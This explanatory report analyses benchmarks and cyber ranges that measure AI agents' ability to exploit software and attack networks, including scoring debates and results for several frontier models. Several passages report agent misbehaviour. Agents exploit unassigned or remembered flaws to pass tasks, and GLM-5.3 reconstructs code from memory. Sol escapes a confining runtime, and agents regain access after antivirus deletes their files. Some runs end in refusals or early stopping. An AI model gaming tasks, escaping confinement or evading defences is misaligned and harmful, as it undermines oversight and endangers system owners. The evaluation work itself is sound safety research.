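OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this rule to five attempts per flaw and reports a score of 100% for Astra. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated, because the flaws are public and may have been in Astra's training data. It built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. This version counts only arbitrary code execution, in V8 or in official Chrome releases. Astra scored 39.0%. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The drop from 100% to 39.0% does not isolate the effect of prior exposure, because the newer version also has a stricter scoring rule and some of its flaws may not allow code execution at all.

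Both versions specify which flaw the agent should use, so neither tests whether it can find one. In practice, an attacker would also need the exploit to work when the target's exact version is uncertain, and to deliver a useful payload without setting off security software. Lee and Brumley did not test either of these in the original version.

### ExploitGym: only the intended flaw counts

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of software. The original version has 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on V8 and 193 on the Linux kernel. The version OpenAI used for Astra has 869 tasks (502, 181 and 186 respectively).

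The agent starts with the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it does not see the patch. It must attack a separate copy of the program and retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running code without permission. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the flaw named in the task. The agent scores zero if it got in another way, or if it gained extensive control over memory but never ran code.

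The rule about the intended flaw makes a large difference. With two hours per task and standard defences switched off, the original tests gave these results for the two best models:

| Model | Retrieved the secret string | Did so through the intended flaw | Share of the 898 tasks credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% |

GPT-5.5 thus lost credit for 90 of its 210 successful break-ins. In most of the cases Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In a few, it decided the assigned flaw was hopeless and looked for another.

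An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the number of secret strings better indicates how often an agent can break into these programs. Wang and colleagues still prefer the stricter count because old software often contains easier flaws, some of which a model may remember from training. An agent that uses one of these has not shown that it can exploit the harder flaw in the task. Defenders also use such tests to learn how dangerous a particular flaw is, which they can't learn from a break-in through a different one. ExploitBench's check for code execution doesn't consider which flaw the agent used. In one of OpenAI's runs, Astra failed with the assigned flaw and then achieved code execution through another that it recalled.

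When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with standard defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The usual headline score therefore reflects easier conditions than most attackers face. However, each agent attempted each task only once, and the two models solved rather different sets of tasks. Mythos Preview alone solved 56 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 26, so an attacker with access to both could do more than either score indicates.

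By September 2026, Astra had scored 42.4% on the 869-task version and Sol 30.3%, with a cap on tokens but no time limit. A perfect score is probably impossible, because the benchmark's makers estimate, according to Epoch AI, that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution, even with defences off. If that holds for the newer version, Astra exploited between 61% and 71% of the exploitable flaws.

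### Partial credit or all or nothing

Yan argues for partial credit because a score of zero doesn't show how far an agent got. This argument is strongest while models are still failing, because a threshold with a safety margin depends on some warning that the next model may succeed. Partial progress can also be dangerous in itself. Wang and colleagues give no credit for it but acknowledge that a skilled attacker could complete an agent's unfinished exploit.

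A zero on an all-or-nothing task is also hard to interpret because the flaw may be impossible to exploit, or the agent may have refused or given up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 of ExploitGym's tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The records show that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw unexploitable.

Partial credit has a weakness because someone has to decide what each step is worth. ExploitBench gives every flag the same weight, although the steps differ greatly in difficulty. An agent that only reaches the patched code and triggers each flaw in all three ways earns 5 of 16 flags, or 31%, without gaining any control over the program. A model that earned 14 flags on every flaw but never took over the program would score 87.5%, slightly more than the 86.6% of the invented model above, which had 30 complete exploits. Most people would consider the model with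 the exploits far more dangerous. The flags can also come from different attempts, so the score may combine results that no single attempt achieved.

All-or-nothing scoring avoids these problems. A result such as "the model ran unauthorised code on 42% of the targets" is easy to understand, and it corresponds to thresholds such as OpenAI's, which refer to functional exploits. The same rule also works for a browser, a database and an operating system. The upper part of ExploitBench's ladder, however, depends on how V8 is built, so a similar ladder for other software would need new flags and checks.

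The count of complete exploits is the better measure of whether a model has crossed a threshold for working exploits, while partial credit is more useful for judging how near a weaker model is. Testers can get both from the same runs. SRE-Bench publishes both, and the difference can be large. In the public set-up, Sol completed 61% of the individual tasks but fully solved only 31.5% of the binaries. A developer that reports a ladder score could likewise state how many flaws the model fully exploited and where it stopped on the rest.

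### The latest scores

The table gives recent scores for each test. Only scores in the same row come from the same set-up. Scores are from single attempts unless otherwise noted.

| Test | Date | Set-up | Scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Nov 2025 | No hints; some results cover only part of the tasks | Best model 82% | Irregular |
| OpenAI's CTF suite | Aug and Nov 2025 | Pass@12 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76%, GPT-5 27% | Axios |
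| AISI's expert CTFs | Apr 2026 | Average of 5 runs, up to 50 million tokens | Mythos Preview 73% | AISI |
| Atomic Challenges: network attacks / vulnerability research / evasion | Sept 2026 | Average success rate | Astra 100% / 100% / 52%, Sol 94% / 85% / 51% | Irregular |
| CVE-Bench | Sept 2026 | 34 web applications, no source code | No current score; OpenAI retired it as saturated | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | Mid-2026 | OpenAI's models only | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, GPT-5.5 81.8% | Neowin |
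| SEC-bench Pro | Sept 2026 | 183 browser flaws, OpenAI's grading | Astra 85.4%, Sol 79.1% | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench, public | 2026 | Same scaffold, safeguards on, gradable results only | Astra 82.3%, Sol 31.5%, Fable 5.1 26.9%, Opus 5 12.5% | Spence and colleagues |
| SRE-Bench, unrestricted | Sept 2026 | Safeguards off | Astra 88.0%, Sol 55.9% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | Sept 2026 | Partial credit, five attempts combined | Astra 100%, Sol 78.5% | OpenAI |
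| ExploitBench, June–August flaws | Sept 2026 | Code execution only, 300 turns | Astra 39.0%, Sol 5.5% | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | Sept 2026 | 869 tasks, no time limit | Astra 42.4%, Sol 30.3% | OpenAI |

Published tables do not always compare models under the same conditions. OpenAI's announcement lists 12.5% for Claude Opus 5 on SRE-Bench beside Astra's 88.0%. The Opus 5 figure matches its result in the public set-up, so the table probably compares a model with safeguards on to one with safeguards off. Astra was also far ahead of Opus 5 in the public set-up, so the conclusion that it did better still holds. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% without safeguards, about six points below Astra, but the two runs used different scaffolds and prompts, so this gap does not firmly establish which model is better.

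The scores in the announcement's ExploitGym row are also hard to compare. The 30.4% listed for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also lifted the benchmark's six-hour limit for its own models, although it says they work fast enough for this to make little difference. But a change of set-up can affect scores substantially. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of ExploitGym's tasks in the original two-hour test and 26% in the figures published with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a larger difference than the one between Sol and Astra.

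## Testing whole attacks on simulated networks

A working exploit for the dental clinics' booking page gives an attacker control of a server that holds no patient records. The attacker still has to find a way through the rest of the network to the records. ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't test this step, because each task ends once the agent has taken over one program.

An agent on a cyber range has to plan, carry information from one machine to the next and recover from its own mistakes, often for many hours. Recovery matters a great deal in a long attack. If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step attack, and the first failure ends the attack, it completes the attack about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the agent notices each failure and gets a second, equally good try, its chance of success at each step rises to 99.75% and its chance of completing the attack to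 about 95%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, but the example shows why success on single tasks is a poor predictor of success on a network.

### How testers build a range

Testers fill a range with virtual machines (simulated computers) and restrict which of them can connect to each other, so an agent may have to take over a web server to reach the database behind it. Most machines on a real network are of no immediate use to an attacker, and some ranges reproduce this. AgentCyberRange, a public benchmark from Fudan University (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), has 156 machines across eight ranges, and 113 of them are decoys that play no part in the planned attacks.

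The agent's starting position determines how much of an attack the range tests. An agent that starts outside the network has to break in first. One that starts with access to an internal machine only has to extend that access, so its success doesn't show that it could have got in by itself.

The agent also needs a goal that a program can check, such as copying a specific record. Many ranges include milestones, which are intermediate results that show how far an unsuccessful run got.

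Designers of a simulated network can plant a route to the goal by leaving a chain of weaknesses in place, or they can secure the network as well as they can and see whether the agent finds a way through. A planted route guarantees that the attack is possible and gives testers a list of steps to score. But it has the same drawback as a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, because the agent is looking for something known to exist. Without a planted route, the test is closer to a real attack, but if every model fails, the testers can't tell whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable way in.

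### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges both have planted routes. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and the agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data. The steps include stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The agent works through a simple scaffold with standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. That is too much text for a model to process at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work during the run.

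AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. None of the seven completed the attack.

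Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The version AISI reported on in April 2026 averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after its April report, was the second model to succeed. gentic.news reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while a later AISI post gives 3 of 10 without mentioning the lower figure. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with ten runs per model, even the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance.

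AISI has also changed its estimate of how long a human expert would need to complete The Last Ones. It estimated 14 hours in its paper and 20 in the April report, although the attack had 32 steps in both. A claim that a model completed "20 hours of expert work" therefore relies on a rough estimate.

Cooling Tower, the other early range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. It has only seven steps, but they proved harder. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure doesn't show how well it can attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

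Both ranges are easier than most real targets. They simulate small networks where the attacker already has access and there are no security staff or defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

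### Zero Energy

AISI's next major test was much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. It worked with the US security firm SpecterOps, which had also designed and built its earlier ranges, according to an AISI quotation in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the security architecture. The builders anticipated likely attacks and tried to block them, and they did not deliberately include a route to the goal.

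*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network from AISI's technical report. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines: general company business, network management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and each machine has software meant to block attacks automatically.

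The agent started on a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details or internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows machines. To prove this, it had to recover the scrambled version of the main administrator's password that the network stores. It received no guidance beyond this goal.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

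| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many news stories, including Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that this doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker, because it compares attacking a network with building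 one.

The two Astra models worked in a way AISI had not seen from agents on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They succeeded through this kind of security research rather than by recognising a familiar weakness and applying a known technique.

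AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do and not what a customer can get the released products to do. The technical report lists several ways in which the range was easier than a well-run company network:

- The range had automatic defences, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. GPT-6 Astra could work for nearly two days with nobody looking for it.
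- AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates stored login secrets, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines.
- The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026, so they may have lacked fixes that a careful company would have installed by November.

Other differences could have made the attack easier or harder. The network is small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. An attacker has less to search, but also fewer weaknesses to find and nobody to trick into revealing a password.

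The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that face the outside world. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that it can measure breaking in and spreading through the network separately.

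Despite the misconfiguration, Zero Energy is strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal services, at least if nobody is monitoring it. They did so in all 23 completed runs, through weaknesses that the designers had not put there. Zero Energy is not good evidence that the models can break into such a network from outside, because the misconfiguration meant they didn't have to. The misconfiguration did not make the range trivial, since Sol failed every attempt, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

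In AISI's view, the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. The relevant part of OpenAI's definition requires novel, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. There is good evidence that the attack was novel, but weaker evidence that it was end-to-end, because the set-up error removed the first stage. Whether the target was hardened depends on how much weight one gives to the lack of a security team. Irregular reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if "fully hardened" means more than Zero Energy's defences, but neither organisation gives a definition that would settle this.

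AISI also regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have led to faster attacks or success against stronger defences. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It has not yet tested other companies' models on the range, so Zero Energy can't show whether OpenAI's models are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's.

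### Testing more than one network

Even a very realistic range is only one network, and a model may do well on it because the network happens to suit its strengths. AISI's 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra show that the model attacks Zero Energy reliably, but not how it would do against a company with different software and network layout. One way to find out is to test each model on more scenarios.

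Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests agents on simulated networks in ten long attack scenarios that require them to plan, adapt and recover from failures. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

If each scenario counts equally towards the 59%, Astra must have succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at the nine scenarios it solved (5.9 / 9 is roughly 66%). It could therefore carry out most of the attacks, but not reliably on the first try. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders cannot judge how closely they resemble real networks or how well defended they are.

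Anyone can run AgentCyberRange or inspect how it works. One part tests attacks on web applications. The other uses the eight ranges to test what an agent can do from an entry point into a company's internal network. By default, the agent gets only the address of that entry point. In easier versions, it also gets a map of the network, or a map and details of the weaknesses. It has two hours and at most 500 steps to take over as many machines as it can. The grader looks for a marker on each machine, and the marker also shows whether the agent gained ordinary or administrator-level control.

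Some ranges include defences that AISI's first two ranges lacked. Antivirus software deletes suspicious files, and some machines restart from time to time, so the agent loses its access unless it has prepared a way back in. A second AI agent may also act as a defender and react to noisy scanning or repeated failed logins.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 31.7% over three attempts, or 46.3% with the most detailed hints. The next best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 15.0%, not counting 12 runs that ended because the model refused to continue. Liu and colleagues call these averages "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but they are estimates of pass@1. GPT-5.5's pass@3 in the usual sense was 43.9%.

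Results varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. In some ranges, the best agents took over almost everything, and in others they got no further than the entry point. The same agent's results could also vary widely between attempts on the same machine. GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt on a vulnerable service when it used a ready-made tool, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

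Liu and colleagues' study of the failures found problems that a range can reveal but a single task cannot. The agents often wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness, where an experienced attacker would have moved on. In one scenario, the agent had the skill to take over a company wiki but did not search it properly for passwords, so it never found the way to the next two systems.

The agents handled some defences better than others. After antivirus software deleted their files, they altered the files and quickly regained access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services that exist only to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs. This fits Irregular's finding that evasion was the weakest of the three skills in its Atomic Challenges. A defender who responded to those warnings might have stopped attacks that were scored as successful.

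AgentCyberRange's results are not directly comparable with AISI's. GPT-5.5's share of machines on AgentCyberRange is a different measure from its 3 complete attacks out of 10 on The Last Ones, and the time limits differ greatly. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took more than twice as long as AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit. That limit makes it affordable to test many models, but the results will understate the ability of any agent that succeeds by experimenting patiently.

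### Counting steps or completed attacks

Partial credit on a range, as on a single exploit, shows that models are improving before any of them can complete the attack. If AISI had counted only completed attacks on The Last Ones, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and the results would not have shown the improvement from GPT-4o's 1.7 steps to Opus 4.6's 9.8.

But a step count can exaggerate how close a model is to completing the attack, because the steps, like ExploitBench's flags, are not equal. The best run in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%, so the later steps are evidently much longer.

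An average can also combine very different runs. Mythos Preview's first version averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven runs, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the difference between the two models came from the three complete attacks.

Steps are even harder to count when an agent finds its own route. On a range with a planted route, an agent that finds a shortcut may skip several milestones and score lower than one that follows the planted route and fails near the end. AISI couldn't list the steps for Zero Energy in advance because it didn't know of a way in. If it had made taking over the outward-facing machines the first milestone, the router mistake would have let the models skip it.

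AgentCyberRange counts captured machines, which avoids some of these problems. An attacker can score by any route, and each captured machine is real damage even if the attacker never reaches the main target. An attacker who captures the dental clinics' file server could shut it down and demand a ransom without seeing the patient records. But a simple count gives a machine that holds nothing of value the same weight as the one that holds the records.

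As with single exploits, the number of complete successes is the better guide to whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it helps to know where the other runs stopped. If most of them stopped at the same obstacle, the next model may need only one new skill to complete the attack. Failures in many places suggest a more general lack of reliability.

The number of completed attacks may no longer distinguish the strongest models. Both Astra models scored 100% on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 36% of its predecessor's, and its median cost was 39%. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt about two and a half times as many networks of this kind with the newer model.

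## Testing against real, current software

Zero Energy had no planted route to its goal, but AISI still built the network for the test. Evaluators now also test agents on real products, such as phones, browsers and databases. In the dental clinics example, testers would give the agent the latest version of the picture-reading program, with every published fix installed. They would then tell it to read a protected file on the server, without anyone knowing beforehand whether that was possible.

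### Why prepared targets were no longer enough

One reason for the change is benchmark saturation. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that the security company Armadin took four weeks to get its agents past every public cyber benchmark, using extra training and human expertise.

Another reason to test against real, current software is that a model may remember known flaws from its training, as Astra may have done on ExploitBench. Planting new flaws in open-source code works poorly as a remedy, because a model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered copy and look for the difference. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular planted such flaws and tested whether GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could find them. In about 80% of the successful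 runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. In some runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so the 80% overstates how many successes depended on it. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using remembered code. Natural flaws that nobody has discovered avoid the problem, because the code the model remembers contains them too.

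Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces the firm's benchmark of that name, explains why counting the bugs that models find in popular software is a poor measurement. The count depends on the choice of software, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. A bug may also be useless to an attacker, for instance because the faulty code never runs in a normal installation.

### How FrontierCyber works

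Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges use real products. Each challenge sets a system, a goal and a starting position, which are the same for every model. The system might be a physical phone, a router or a database server, with its usual defences on wherever the set-up allows. The goal might be to read someone's messages or run code on the server. The starting position covers the agent's access, tools, information and budget. The agent has to find its own route to the goal.

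Grading works much as it does in a CTF. Irregular hides a string that the agent can obtain only by reaching the goal, so a program can confirm success even if nobody knew the goal was reachable. Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress, such as an app with a unique name installed on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps a phone contains, so if that name appears in the reasoning of an agent confined to the browser, the agent has probably found a flaw. Experts review the attempts that a program can't judge.

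Irregular can reset its devices and repeat a run from the same position, but companies still patch their products, and researchers publish flaws that were secret a month earlier. Irregular therefore saves dated versions of the benchmark, called snapshots, and compares two models only if it tested them on the same snapshot at the same time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but 34 of 226 (15%) in the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the first figure with Astra's would exaggerate the difference between the models. To measure a trend over time, testers have to keep retesting old models.

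A fix published shortly before a run can turn a test of finding an unknown flaw into a test of exploiting a newly published one, as happened in one of Sol's runs. The goal was to escape from a runtime (a program that executes other code) that was meant to confine the agent. The runtime's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the run began. Sol noticed the fix, suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. The next official release, which included the fix, came out four days later.

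### Predicting difficulty without knowing the answer

The maker of a CTF knows the solution and can judge how hard the challenge is, but Irregular has to predict difficulty from each challenge's features. These include the programming language, how thoroughly researchers have examined the software, how often they have found flaws in it, the agent's starting privileges, the defences, and how many flaws an attack would probably have to combine. For a phone, Irregular starts from the score for comparable software, such as a browser if the attack has to come through a web page, then adjusts it for the goal and the device's settings. It sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and revisits its predictions after seeing what the models did.

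Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in September 2026, compared with Sol's 34. Irregular gives these success rates by band:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but this could be chance. Seven of the challenges are Elite. A split of the other 219 into roughly 40 Easy, 90 Medium and 90 Hard would fit the published totals. With bands of that size, a gap as large as Astra's nine points would arise about one time in five even if Medium and Hard challenges were equally difficult. Sol's gap would be only one or two challenges. The agreement between the two models adds little evidence against chance, because they attempted the same challenges.

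The predictions may also be systematically wrong. A large, complicated program is hard for a person to read, but it has more places for a flaw, and an agent may read it much faster. Several challenges might also involve the same software, so one discovery could solve more than one of them.

Whatever the cause, the bands don't reliably rank challenges by difficulty. Sol's success rate is almost the same in the first three, so the predictions are almost no help in identifying which of those challenges it could solve. They work better for Astra, but only in separating Easy challenges from the rest, so its 39% on Hard challenges is not evidence that it has moved beyond Medium difficulty. The overall comparison of 86 with 34 is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the labels.

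The Elite result is slightly more informative for Astra than for Sol. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones and outcomes were independent, Astra would have about a 3% chance of failing all seven, and Sol about 27%.

Solving a challenge does not always mean the attack would work on a product as people normally use it. One of Astra's discoveries let it run code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. A more directly useful discovery let an attacker with network access to the latest release of a widely used database server run commands on it. In its earlier test, Sol had also found a way to run commands on a widely used database server, but the attacker needed a read-only account. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, solved none of the challenges, though Irregular's *Assessing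 GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records some relevant partial progress.

### OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's own experts tested whether Astra could find and exploit zero-days by itself in a few well-defended targets, including a browser and an operating system kernel. This let them concentrate their efforts, whereas a benchmark of 226 challenges has to spread its budget widely. In most vulnerability research with AI, a human specialist suggests ideas, points the agent to promising code and steers it away from dead ends. In these tests, OpenAI allowed the experts only to supervise for safety and check the results, not to share their knowledge or influence the direction of the research.

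Astra received the goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at a very high reasoning setting. It also had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the agent.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. The final version escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The request changed the target but gave Astra no help with the method, so it hardly weakens the claim that Astra worked autonomously. The missing protections show why such tests need experts, because a less careful team might have reported the first result as a success against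 the real product.

The operating-system attack took 12 hours. It gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, so an attacker would already need some access. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra completed the attack with one of the flaws it found, but according to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, it combined several.

These results contributed to Astra's Critical rating. They are good evidence that Astra can do such work at least sometimes, but they don't show how often, because OpenAI gives no success rate. The elapsed time may also greatly understate the amount of searching involved. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the 41 hours spent on the browser, they would have used more than 2,600 agent-hours. There is also no result for Sol under the same conditions. In earlier tests, OpenAI had found that Sol could discover vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits,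 but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI compared Astra and Sol directly on Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges. The targets are five runtimes, 14 programs that read particular file formats, and three proxies that filter a system's outgoing internet traffic. OpenAI chose them to resemble software in its own systems, where it wants to know which outer layers of defence need strengthening. The agent gets the source code and has to retrieve a hidden flag, as in a CTF, but all the vulnerabilities except one are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets (four runtimes, five file readers and one proxy), and Sol succeeded on one runtime.

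### What testers owe the makers of the software

A tester who finds a flaw in a real product has to report it to its maintainers and keep the details secret until they have fixed it, which can take months. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the security company Wiz, whose researchers used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. They found it on 19 August 2026 and reported it five days later. The PHP team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October, nine weeks after the discovery.

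Until the details of a flaw are public, outsiders can't check an evaluation that depends on it. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because those details weren't public yet. Once the details are published, anyone can check the result, but later models may have learned the answer from them.

Testers can take on this duty unintentionally. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that, as the firm made its tests more realistic, its agents began to find real bugs, including three zero-days in two open-source programs. Astra also found and used two zero-days while being tested on OpenAI's updated version of ExploitBench, which was meant to test known flaws.

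The reports also take up the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, says his team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 because they had been crowding out nearly all its other work.

### A better model or a larger search?

FrontierCyber and OpenAI's expert-led tests both require a working attack, so neither separately measures how well a model finds flaws. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated. It therefore looked at what happened after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme.

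Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Among the participants, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared the model to elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Those models included OpenAI's, however, and Epoch AI notes that participants who received free credits are not neutral.

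Spending on the search rose at the same time, partly because of Anthropic's credits. Either a model 3.6 times as productive as its predecessor or the old model with a budget at least 3.6 times as large could explain the May figure. The published vulnerabilities don't show which explanation is right, because nobody recorded how much each organisation spent before and after.

Two claims support the larger-search explanation. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is much easier than finding that piece among millions of lines. A model that calls too much code suspicious would also recognise many real flaws, so one needs to know how often it raises false alarms. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by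 APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher reports that he reproduced frontier models' findings using older Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 in a workflow he built. Reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it, but he also reports finding new zero-days, which is stronger evidence.

Experience with curl at first seems to support the same conclusion. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a scan of curl's roughly 176,000 lines of code, which someone with access to Mythos ran for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI describes all four rejected findings as false positives.) Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, and Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much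 better than those tools. He acknowledged that they had had more and easier bugs to find, and that curl was only one project.

Curl still had many undiscovered vulnerabilities after Mythos scanned it, though Epoch AI may be right to have inferred that earlier tools had already found what Mythos could have found. Stenberg's post set off a wave of research, and the next release of curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, according to AISLE, which had found six of them. One of the six was the oldest security flaw anyone had reported in curl, so it was presumably in the code that Mythos had scanned. In late August, Stenberg reported that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that his company, AISLE, then submitted 29 reports, and that the curl team soon accepted six of them as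 vulnerabilities, all of low severity. In October, the team was preparing to fix another 22 vulnerabilities, including one that Stenberg rated high severity.

An empty report therefore shows only that one search has stopped finding flaws. Fort takes AISLE's success as evidence that the system around a model matters more than the model. He has a product to sell, but the curl team independently confirmed that the six flaws were real by accepting them. He doesn't specify the model or the budget in his account, so AISLE may have searched more cleverly or just spent more.

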